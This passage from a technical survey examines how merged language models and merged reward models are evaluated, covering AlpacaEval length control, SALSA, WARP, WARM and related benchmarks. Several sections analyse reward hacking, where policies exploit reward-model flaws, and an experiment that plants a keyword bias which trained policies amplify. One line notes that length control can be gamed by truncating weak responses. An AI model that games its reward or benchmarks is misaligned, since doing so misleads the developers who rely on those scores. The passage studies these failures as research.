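where $\operatorname{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, and $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses. The standard deviation $s$ puts their difference on a common scale, and the tanh function levels off, so that a response twenty times too long counts for little more than one ten times too long. The number $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how much length matters for this pair of models. Finally, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi$ how strongly that difficulty affects each model.

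The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the verdicts on all models on the leaderboard.
2. Fit the remaining numbers separately for each model, so that adding a model does not change anyone else's score.
3. Set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions.

For example, a merged model might have a strength term of 0.2, a $\phi$ of 0.6 and responses one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its length term is then $0.6 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.46$. Without the instruction term, the uncorrected probability is $\operatorname{logistic}(0.2 + 0.46)$, or 66%. Removing the length term as well lowers it to 55%.

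Correcting for response length can reverse a ranking. One open model trained on preference pairs wrote responses more than twice as long as those of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its uncorrected win rate was 34.9%, against 15.8% for GPT-4. After the correction, its win rate fell to 30.0% and GPT-4's rose to 30.2%. The open models that dropped the most places had generally been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on preferences. A merge of such models might therefore outscore a parent model partly because it writes longer responses.

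Length control does not remove the problem completely. Asking Claude 2.1 for as much detail as possible raised its corrected score from 25.3% to 30.3%. The correction also takes some credit away from models that write more because they include useful details. Developers could exploit it by cutting short every response except the good ones, so that the regression attributes the bad results to length. GPT-4 responses cut in this way scored 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. Dubois and colleagues lowered the corrected score to 12.2% by adding a penalty on large values of $\phi$.

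Judges also respond to style, including the presence of lists, and may favour their own responses. Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% when it judged its own responses. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, so the ranking was much more stable than the gaps between models. When a merge and its parent are a few points apart, using a second judge from another developer is an easy precaution.

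### SALSA

*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) makes an often-cited claim that merging improves win rates. Its method uses a merged model during training, but the final policy is not a merge.

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer first fine-tunes a base model on example responses, then trains a reward model on preference pairs. The developer next trains the policy to write responses with a high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model. In the notation below, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $r$ the reward, and the aim is to maximise

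$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference. We can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between their log probabilities under the two models. A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

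The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model from which the policy starts. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned a second model that differed only in its random seed and used the average of the two as the reference, a method they call SALSA. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train policies from the small open models Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, some with the averaged reference and others with the ordinary one. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the responses on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard v0.1 and test prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset also used for preference training. The table gives SALSA's win rate against ordinary PPO. The 95% intervals are calculated from the numbers of wins, losses and ties, treating the two turns of an MT-Bench question as independent.

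| Benchmark | Model | Wins / losses / ties | Win rate, % | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Llama 2 7B | 29 / 21 / 110 | 52.50 | 48.2 to 56.8 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral 7B | 30 / 24 / 105 | 51.89 | 47.4 to 56.4 |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 2B | 37 / 14 / 109 | 57.19 | 53.0 to 61.4 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama 2 7B | 102 / 62 / 335 | 54.01 | 51.5 to 56.5 |
| Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B | 109 / 65 / 326 | 54.40 | 51.8 to 57.0 |
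| Arena-Hard | Gemma 2B | 154 / 117 / 229 | 53.70 | 50.5 to 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 2 7B | 477 / 447 / 1,075 | 50.75 | 49.3 to 52.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | 497 / 401 / 1,102 | 52.40 | 50.9 to 53.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma 2B | 174 / 147 / 1,660 | 50.68 | 49.8 to 51.6 |

All nine win rates are above 50%, but four of the intervals include 50%. The PPO baseline was also weak on Arena-Hard, where PPO had hardly improved the fine-tuned models it started from. PPO policies had win rates of only 50.4% to 50.6% against those models, and for Gemma 2B the judge declared 91% of the comparisons ties.

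Chegini and colleagues attribute the gains to the position of the merged reference model. Before any reinforcement learning, they interpolated linearly between two fine-tuned models and recorded the mean reward on MT-Bench prompts. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which is larger than the Gemma model in the main experiment, the reward rose towards the midpoint and fell beyond it. With three fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, rewards were higher near their average than at any of the three, and lower outside the triangle between them. These tests evaluated merged models directly, but a reward model supplied the scores. The win-rate tables do not include the averaged model, so they cannot show whether it would have done as well as SALSA without reinforcement learning.

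Two further experiments tested other explanations. With the second fine-tuned model alone as the reference for Mistral 7B, SALSA won only 43.07% of comparisons against PPO, so the second model was not simply a better reference. Averaging separate penalties for the policy's distance from each fine-tuned model gave win rates of 47% and 48% against PPO. Averaging the weights therefore seems to matter, not just having two models.

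For both methods, the researchers chose the KL coefficient with the highest win rate. The appendix gives the values, 0.2 for PPO and 0.01 for SALSA, but does not name the data used to choose them. If the researchers used the benchmarks in the table, the results are affected by selection bias, probably most for the method with more coefficients to choose from. In a related experiment on Arena-Hard, they varied the mix of the two reference models and readjusted the coefficient each time for the best win rate over PPO, which favours SALSA.

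### How much nine win rates prove

With $W$ wins, $L$ losses and $n$ comparisons, a win rate is 50% plus half the lead $(W-L)/n$, so its standard error is half that of the lead, or about $\frac{1}{2n}\sqrt{W+L-(W-L)^2/n}$. Ties make the interval narrower because each counts as one half, which is never far from the average. SALSA scored 54.01% on 500 prompts. A reader with only those figures might treat every comparison as a win or a loss and calculate an interval of 49.6% to 58.4%, which includes 50%, but the actual counts give 51.5% to 56.5%. Developers should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentage. The counts also show that GPT-4 Turbo preferred SALSA's Llama response 62% of the time when it picked a winner.

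MT-Bench is less precise because it is small. Without ties, the margin would be almost 8 points either way even if all 160 responses were independent. The ties reduce it to a little over 4 points, but each second turn continues the conversation from the first, so the two verdicts probably tend to agree. If they always agreed, the benchmark would provide only 80 independent observations, and the margin for Llama 2 would be about 6 points. Gemma's 57.19% would still be distinguishable from 50%, although the highest of nine results is the most likely to be inflated by chance.

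If the two methods were equally good, three independent comparisons would all favour SALSA by chance one time in eight, and nine would all do so one time in 512. The three Arena-Hard win rates average 54.0%, with an interval of 52.4% to 55.6% if their errors are independent.

The three win rates are not fully independent, because all three pairs of policies answered the same 500 prompts. If those prompts happened to suit SALSA, they could have raised all three win rates. In the extreme case where the three errors are perfectly correlated, the interval is 51.3% to 56.8%. The comparisons also share a judge. Any bias it has towards longer or more detailed responses would push every result the same way, and adding prompts would not reduce it. The judge was told to ignore length and order, but it may not have done so, and the win rates are not corrected for length.

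The nine results also come from only three pairs of policies. If one PPO run went badly, SALSA would gain on all three benchmarks for that model. Repeating the reinforcement learning with new seeds would test for this, but using more prompts would not. The Arena-Hard results make it fairly likely that GPT-4 Turbo prefers these SALSA policies to these PPO policies, but they are much weaker evidence that the method itself works better.

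### Comparing policies at an equal distance from the start

The SALSA and PPO policies may also have moved different distances from their starting models. SALSA's KL coefficient was one-twentieth of PPO's, and the researchers say that a merged reference allows a larger KL divergence. When they tried PPO with the smaller coefficient, it produced gibberish. With a high coefficient, SALSA's responses shrank towards nothing, because an empty response has a divergence of zero.

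A policy's distance from its starting model matters because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. A policy that moves further is more likely to produce responses that score highly without being good, and it may also lose general skills that the starting model had. Two policies with equal rewards are therefore not equally good if one moved much further.

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared policies at the same KL divergence. They trained the policies from the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured each policy's divergence from the fine-tuned model where training began. With no KL penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but the divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 training steps. The researchers attribute most of the rise in reward to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward model.

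Their method has three stages. In the first, each policy trains with a reference that slowly follows it, namely a running average of its own weights. In the second, SLERP combines two or more policies whose training differed only in the order of the prompts. In the third, the merged policy moves part of the way back towards the initial model:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_0 + \eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$$

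Here $\theta_0$ is the fine-tuned model, not the original base model. Setting $\eta$ to 1 keeps the full merge, and setting it to 0 returns the initial model. Each value in between gives a policy with its own reward and KL divergence, and these points form a curve. The researchers compared this curve with the points that the individual policies passed through during training.

Suppose a fully trained parent has a reward of 0.8 at a divergence of 40, while the merge has 0.7 at 20. Neither is plainly better. But if an earlier checkpoint of the parent had only 0.6 at a divergence of 20, the merge has a higher reward at the same divergence. In the experiments, the merged policies' curves of reward against divergence lay above their parents' throughout, and merging up to five policies raised the curve further. These experiments compare merges with their parents much more directly than SALSA does.

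Comparing models at equal distance is especially important for merges, because merging itself changes the distance. The policies' task vectors were almost at right angles, so the plain average of two is only about 71% as long as each one, whereas SLERP keeps the full length. Ramé and colleagues found that SLERP gave higher rewards at a slightly higher divergence, while the plain average lowered the divergence and raised the reward less.

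Comparing policies at equal KL still depends on the reward model, which was also used to train them. Ramé and colleagues therefore compared the policies' responses to held-out prompts side by side with those of three Mistral models. They scored each comparison from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better), with 0 for a tie.

| Average preference score against | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
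|---|---|---|---|
| One policy with the moving reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first round | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third round | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first round, which merges two policies, gained 0.05 to 0.07 over a single policy. Later gains were smaller and stopped at the third round. Each new round trains two more policies from the previous round's result, so by the third round the method had used 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for one policy at the default setting. The table doesn't show whether a single policy with the same total compute would have matched this result.

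Researchers working on topics other than merging also compare rewards at equal KL. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL throughout training, because the final reward could have required an unreasonably large divergence. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* also plots reward against KL, by varying $\beta$, but its new method uses two references, the initial model and the current policy, and the plot shows a mixture of the two divergences. That mixture may be smaller than the divergence from the initial model alone, which could make the method look better than it is. A fair test measures every policy's divergence from the same model, even if some policies trained with another reference. For SALSA, that would mean measuring the divergence of both kinds of policy from the fine-tuned model where they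 started.

### Merging models trained on preferences

The parents in the WARP experiments were trained in almost the same way. Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, tested parents trained on preferences by different methods. They trained copies of a 12-billion-parameter Polish model with DPO, ORPO or KTO. DPO and ORPO learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each response. They merged models trained by the same method and by different methods, and repeated each merge three times with newly shuffled training data.

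Llama 3.1 70B compared the merged models' responses to 181 prompts with answers written by people. It judged five qualities, including factual accuracy, conciseness and proactivity, and two kinds of error in refusing requests. The reported score is a win-tie rate, which counts a tie as a full success. A model with 20 wins, 50 ties and 30 losses would have a win-tie rate of 70%, but a win rate of 45% if ties counted as half a win. A win-tie rate above 50% therefore does not show that a model won more often than it lost against the human answers.

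The table shows how far the equal-weight merges scored above or below the mean of their two parents, averaged over all seven measures.

| Difference from parents' mean, percentage points | Plain average | SLERP |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO with DPO | −5.7 | +1.4 |
| ORPO with KTO | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| DPO with KTO | −4.8 | −0.8 |
| ORPO with ORPO | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| DPO with DPO | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| KTO with KTO | −0.6 | +0.7 |

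Motyka and colleagues conclude that merging different kinds of parent models by plain averaging did no worse than merging parents of the same kind. Their own results don't support this for two of the three mixed pairs. Most of the loss was in proactivity, which fell by 20 points for ORPO with DPO and 22 for DPO with KTO. SLERP did better for all three mixed pairs, but it produced broken models until the researchers used plain averaging for the normalisation layers, which control the size of a network's internal signals.

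The researchers also report that two of the SLERP merges, ORPO with KTO and ORPO with ORPO, beat the better parent overall, but they led the parents' mean by only 1.6 and 0.8 points. With 181 prompts, a single win-tie rate near 70% has a margin of error of almost 7 points either way. Comparing models on the same prompts and averaging over seven measures reduces that margin, but confirming leads this small would still take a larger test. The three repetitions reduce the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of prompts.

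Du and Lin tested their method, DiDi-Merging, on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for different tasks, first on example responses and then on preference pairs. DiDi-Merging stores one shared set of weight changes and a smaller set for each task, and it adds the right set for each prompt. For language models, this takes twice the storage of a single model. DiDi-Merging therefore doesn't produce one merged model in the usual sense, and neither do the two rival methods in the comparison, Twin-Merging and FREE-Merging. The test also supplied the correct task for every prompt, which a deployed system would have to identify itself.

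| | Llama: AlpacaEval 2, % | Llama: MT-Bench | Qwen: AlpacaEval 2, % | Qwen: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.3 | 8.4 | 34.2 | 8.4 |
| Separate specialists | 65.4 | 9.0 | 63.6 | 9.0 |
| Twin-Merging | 52.4 | 8.2 | 53.3 | 7.8 |
| FREE-Merging | 54.1 | 8.3 | 53.6 | 8.2 |
| DiDi-Merging | 59.5 | 8.7 | 58.7 | 8.7 |

On AlpacaEval, which was scored with length control, DiDi-Merging beat FREE-Merging by 5.4 and 5.1 points but stayed 5.9 and 4.9 points below the specialists. If the judge gave plain wins and losses, a score near 60% on 805 instructions would have a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the gaps. The specialists had trained on UltraFeedback and similar preference data, and for general chat an external reward model chose the better response. Part of their lead over the starting models may therefore reflect overlap between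 the training signal and the judge's preferences.

The rival methods, Twin-Merging and FREE-Merging, score at least 19 points above the starting models on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly below them on MT-Bench. Testing on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have shown a large gain for all three methods, including DiDi-Merging. One possible reason for the difference is that MT-Bench includes mathematics, coding and follow-up questions, while AlpacaEval 2 mostly contains simpler requests. The MT-Bench differences are also small. If grades varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single average over 160 grades would have a margin of error of about 0.3, as large as DiDi-Merging's lead over the starting models.

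The overall averages hide this disagreement. Du and Lin average ten benchmarks and treat an MT-Bench grade of 8.7 out of 10, for example, as 8.7%. Twin-Merging's loss of 0.6 on MT-Bench with Qwen therefore lowers the average by only 0.06 points. If the grade were rescaled to 0 to 100, the same loss would lower the average by 0.6 points.

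## Accuracy benchmarks for merged reward models

Developers can test a reward model without a judge. They take preference pairs with a known better response, have the reward model score both responses, and count how often the better one gets the higher score. Write $y_i^+$ for the better response to prompt $x_i$ and $y_i^-$ for the worse one. Over $n$ pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

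where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Guessing scores 50%.

When the labels come from people, even an ideal reward model scores below 100%, because people disagree. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) cites 72.6% agreement between the labellers of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. If each labeller sides with the majority view with the same probability on every pair, 73% agreement implies a probability of about 84%, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. A reward model that always matched the majority would then score about 84% against a single labeller's verdicts.

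On some benchmarks, the reward model must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing scores 25%. This is higher than the 12.5% expected from three independent coin flips because all three comparisons involve the same best response, and one high score by chance can win them all.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but in reinforcement learning the reward would then have ten times as much weight relative to the KL penalty. Two reward models with equal accuracy can therefore produce quite different policies.

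### What the benchmarks vary

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of responses in four groups: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. According to Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, its sources include hand-checked responses from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, correct and buggy versions of the same code, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. In its successor, RewardBench 2, the reward model mostly has to pick the best of four responses. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle changes in content and whether style biases its scores.

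Frick and colleagues built the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations from two kinds of label. The first part has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, in which 6,120 people voted on responses from 20 strong models. The second part has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, with 32 responses to each prompt from a single model. Here a reward model has to find the correct responses among similar wrong ones, much as it does when it guides training. Even the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, got only 66.6% of the human pairs right.

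Most of these pairs assume that one response is better for everybody. RMGAP, a benchmark by Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, instead varies what the user wants. Its 1,097 items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and each has four responses that differ in style along five dimensions:

- formality, from casual to highly formal
- conciseness, from terse to verbose
- technicality, from lay language to highly specialised
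- objectivity, from highly subjective to strictly objective
- structural coherence, from fragmented to rigorous

Each dimension has five levels, and any two of an item's four style profiles must differ by at least eight steps in total across the five dimensions. For each response, a language model then writes a prompt that makes that response the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The response that wins under the first prompt should lose under the second, so a reward model that always favours formal or detailed writing cannot do well.

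Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and ways of using a language model as a reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, and picked the best of four responses 49.16% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger general model that ranked all four responses at once, had the highest accuracy on the four-way choice, 49.27%. The Skywork model did best on safety (73.2%) and chat (73.1%) and worst on reasoning (65.9%), where Zhou and Li had checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so the responses differed only in style. It gave the four responses the same ranking under three wordings of a prompt only 58% of the time.

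A policy trained with DPO implies a reward, which depends on how much more probable a response is under the policy than under its reference model. Zhou and Li compared this implied reward with an ordinary reward model from the same Tülu 3 family. The reward model scored 62.7% and the DPO policy 55.4%. Merged DPO policies may therefore not make good reward models.

Zhou and Li list several limits. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, so the items may lack the variety of real requests. The five dimensions leave out cultural context and the user's background, and the five levels simplify a continuum. All the prompts are in English. They also did not train any policies, so they did not test whether a high RMGAP score leads to a better chat model.

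### Which scores predict a better policy

Frick and colleagues trained policies using nine reward models that ranked high on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them to produce a separate training set. The top-ranked response became the preferred one, and another, drawn from a random position in the ranking, became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues then trained a copy of Llama on each set with DPO and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes on these policies and three unmodified Llama models. The table compares each policy's rating with its reward model's average accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

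| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness pairs, % | Arena rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

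Llama 3.1 8B itself was rated 1178. Each rating has a margin of about 10 points, so four of the nine reward models produced policies that were no better than the model they started from. The two columns correlate at about 0.6, but this drops to about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B.

Accuracy on the human pairs had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the ratings slightly better, with a correlation of 0.80, perhaps because training exploits the reward model's weaknesses. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

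These correlations rest on only nine points. The 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared dozens of combinations of metric and category, which inflates the highest correlation. The human pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, which gives the new benchmark an advantage over RewardBench. Because Frick and colleagues chose reward models with high RewardBench scores, they could not test whether RewardBench separates good reward models from poor ones, which it may do well even if it fails to rank the good ones.

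The same difficulty is worse when a developer compares a merged reward model with its parents, because their accuracies often differ by less than a point. A large set of preference pairs can show that such a gap is real, but the developer has to train policies with the merge and with its best parent to find out whether the gap would produce a better policy.

### WARM

WARM, which comes from Google DeepMind like WARP, did just that in early 2024. The method trains several reward models from one pretrained model, on the same preference pairs, and averages their weights. To give the parents different errors, Ramé and colleagues varied three things:

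- the order of the training pairs
- the learning rate and the dropout rate, which is the share of internal signals that training randomly switches off
- the starting point, which was one of three checkpoints saved during supervised fine-tuning

All parent models began with the same output layer, which helps keep their weights compatible. Averaging two checkpoints from a single training run worked less well, because later checkpoints were too similar and earlier ones were less accurate.

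The task was to score summaries of Reddit posts. The training data came from a set of 123,000 posts with summaries by versions of GPT-3. PaLM-L, a large Google model, labelled the better summary in each pair. The parent models were copies of the much smaller PaLM-XXS. For the out-of-distribution test, several versions of a third PaLM model wrote new summaries, which were grouped into 92,000 pairs. Because the task stayed the same and only the source of the summaries changed, the test covers a narrower shift than a move to another preference dataset.

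Ramé and colleagues trained ten parent models, ranked them by accuracy on the out-of-distribution pairs, and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. The out-of-distribution results therefore influenced which models were merged. With 92,000 pairs, luck would raise the best of ten scores by only about 0.2 points, but the chosen parents may still do better on these summaries than on other summaries.

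Averaging improved accuracy only slightly. When Ramé and colleagues merged pairs of parent models, all the accuracies lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%, and merges of up to ten parents stayed below 77%. A single larger reward model, which they used to check the others, reached 80.1%. On accuracy alone, size appears to matter much more than merging.

### Swapped labels

Ramé and colleagues also tested how averaging changes the effect of errors in the training data. They swapped the labels on a random 25% of the training pairs, trained new parent models, and compared weight averaging with a prediction ensemble, which averages the parents' scores.

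On training pairs with swapped labels, low accuracy is a good sign. A reward model that was unaffected by the swaps and judged 77% of pairs correctly would match only 23% of the swapped labels. In the main example, the models matched between 45% and 49%, so they had memorised many of the wrong labels. The merged model matched fewer of them than the ensemble did. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, about equal or better on held-out pairs from the same source, and better on the out-of-distribution pairs. The out-of-distribution gains were at most about two percentage points, although Ramé and colleagues call the merged model "far better" there.

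The proposed explanation uses a simplified two-layer network. If a training run learns to use a feature of the text with probability $p$, the feature's weight in a large ensemble is proportional to $p$. Merging averages both the layer that detects the feature and the layer that uses it, so the feature's weight in a merged model is proportional to $p^2$. If 90% of runs learn one feature and only 20% learn another, the ensemble gives the first 4.5 times the weight of the second, while the merged model gives it about 20 times the weight ($0.81/0.04$). Memorised labels tend to depend on features that few runs share, so merging suppresses them more strongly than ensembling does. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods.

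### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

In best-of-$N$ sampling, a policy writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks one. The KL divergence from the original policy is then at most about

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

or 1.2 for $N = 8$ and 5.9 for $N = 1000$, the two largest values that Ramé and colleagues used. The larger reward model scored the selected summaries higher when a merge of two parents had picked them than when a two-parent ensemble or either parent had, and higher still with six parents. PaLM-L preferred the six-parent merge's choices to randomly chosen summaries up to 92.5% of the time. In one of these tests the second-best parent by accuracy picked better summaries than the best parent did, which again shows how loosely accuracy tracks usefulness.

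The gains were larger in reinforcement learning. During training, the larger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed, a sign of reward hacking. With a merged reward model, the scores rose higher, collapsed later, and were higher at the same KL divergence. Averaging ten parents delayed the collapse more than averaging six but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four parents were too weak.

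In the often-quoted result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps with the six-parent merge as its reward model had a 79.4% win rate against one trained for 3,000 steps with the best single parent. The judge was PaLM-L, with no human judges, and it compared each pair of summaries in both orders to guard against position bias. PaLM-L had also labelled the reward models' training data, so the win rate measures how well each policy's summaries match PaLM-L's preferences. This is a reasonable way to detect reward hacking, because a policy that exploits flaws in its reward model will score lower with PaLM-L, but it is weaker evidence that people would like the summaries.

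The baseline is fairly strict, since the single parent was the best of ten. Ramé and colleagues were more generous to the merge in choosing a checkpoint, using the policy with the highest win rate against the starting model, as judged by PaLM-L. But the result does not depend on that checkpoint alone, because policies trained with merged reward models beat the same baseline over a long stretch of training, even with only two parents.

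Ramé and colleagues also mention merging DPO policies as a promising extension, and cite the benchmark results of NeuralBeagle14-7B in support. The model's maker later agreed that it should carry a contamination flag.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

A gain of about a point in accuracy seems too small to explain a win rate of 79.4%. The two results probably differ because a benchmark measures errors on ordinary responses, while training favours the responses that the reward model overrates most.

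Let the error of parent $i$ on a response be the difference between its score and the response's true quality. Split this error into a part $s$ that all parents share and a part $u_i$ that is independent for each parent. If the two parts have variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$, the average of $M$ parents' scores has the error variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(s + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}u_i\Big) = \sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{M}$$

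If a single parent has a shared variance of 1 and an independent variance of 3, its total variance is 4. Averaging six parents cuts the independent part to 0.5 and the total to 1.5. Averaging ten cuts the total to 1.3, but averaging more cannot bring it below the shared variance of 1.

Suppose we use a reward model to choose among 100 responses of equal quality. If the errors on different responses are independent and normally distributed, the highest error is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. With one parent, the standard deviation is 2, so the chosen response's score is about 5 points too high. Averaging six parents reduces this to about 3.1 points, and even with unlimited parents it is still 2.5. Averaging makes the reward harder to exploit, but a policy can still exploit the errors that all the parents share.

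Shared errors include any that every parent picks up from the common data, labeller or base model. Ramé and colleagues give length as an example. If each parent relies mainly on the length of a summary, the merged model probably will too. The small gain in accuracy suggests that most of the parents' errors on ordinary pairs were shared.

The formula is exact for an ensemble, but averaging weights only approximates averaging predictions. With correct labels, the merged models and the ensembles had almost the same accuracy on the out-of-distribution pairs. Their accuracies differed more with swapped labels, because merging suppressed rare features more strongly than ensembling did.

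Ensembles have two advantages over merges. Unlike the parents of a merge, the members of an ensemble can have different base models and designs, which may make some of their shared error independent. A developer can also see where the members disagree. If three members score one response 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 5 and 1, both average 5, but a developer might reasonably distrust the second score. However, Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain averaging often did about as well as methods that use disagreement. They tested ensembles of only two members because of the extra computation, so their six-parent merge has no ensemble of equal size to compare with.

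### The alignment-tampering test

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested WARM on a bias that is part of the shared error. Developers often collect preference pairs from the model they are about to train. If that model's better responses also have some unwanted feature, the labels will favour both the feature and the quality, and a reward model cannot distinguish which of the two led to the preference.

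To create this situation deliberately, Hahm and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B on two kinds of response to prompts containing the words "can you". One kind was helpful and repeatedly mentioned "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it. The model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Only the preferred response contained "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" about four times in five, so it did not favour the word itself.

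A benchmark made from the same data would reward this bias. A rule that picks the response with the keyword, and guesses if both or neither have it, would get about 70.5% of these pairs right.

Hahm and colleagues trained four kinds of reward model on the biased pairs: an ordinary single model, WARM, InfoRM and RRM. InfoRM is designed to keep only the information that predicts the label. RRM adds training pairs in which a good response to a different prompt loses, so features common to good responses no longer guarantee a win. The researchers tested the reward models on 1,000 pairs written to differ only in the keyword, and also used the models to train policies with PPO. The bias rate, the share of a policy's responses that contain the keyword, was 19.4% before training.

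| Reward model | Prefers the "AI" version in matched pairs, % | Highest bias rate under PPO, % |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.9 | 100 |
| WARM | 96.8 | 100 |
| InfoRM | 87.0 | 59 |
| RRM | 62.6 | 67 |

All four reward models preferred the biased version, and WARM did so most often. Its bias rate under PPO also rose much faster than those of InfoRM and RRM. Four external reward models, which had not seen the biased data, preferred the "AI" version in only 13% to 30% of the matched pairs.

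The average scores suggest why WARM did so badly on the matched pairs. The single model scored the "AI" version 0.61 points higher on average, and WARM scored it 0.64 points higher, so averaging hardly changed the size of the bias. Averaging seems to have reduced the independent error in the score differences, so the same bias decided nearly every pair. If the differences are normally distributed, a preference rate of 76.9% implies a standard deviation of about 0.83 for the single model, and 96.8% implies about 0.35 for WARM.

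The PPO comparison is harder to interpret because the policies with less bias had also improved less. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, WARM's policy ended with a win rate above 90% against the starting policy, whereas those of InfoRM and RRM reached only 64% and 70%. In best-of-$N$ sampling, where $N$ limits how far each reward model can push the policy, bias and win rate rose almost identically for all three methods. InfoRM and RRM may therefore have slowed training as a whole more than they removed the bias. Comparing the bias rates of PPO policies at the same win rate would help settle this.

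These results do not contradict *WARM*, where the wrong labels were random, so each parent memorised them differently and averaging could cancel much of the damage. In the tampering test, the labels were mostly right about quality, and the keyword correlated with quality so consistently that every parent could learn the link. Ramé and colleagues had listed a similar case, involving summary length, as a limitation. The test is artificial, since Hahm and colleagues built the link between keyword and quality themselves, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training. However, they found that the bias still grew when only 5% of the preference pairs contained it.

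The test does undermine a broader argument in *WARM*, that features learned in every run are the ones that generalise. The argument borrows from research on features that stay useful across different environments, but WARM's parent models all train on the same preference pairs, so a feature that appears in every run may only reflect a quirk of those pairs. The argument would be stronger if the parents were trained on data from different groups of labellers, an extension Ramé and colleagues propose, because one group's quirks would then be independent errors, which averaging can reduce. Developers can also run the matched-pair test on any merged reward model and each of its parents, replacing the keyword with length, lists or flattery.

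## Telling transfer to new data from gains on familiar data

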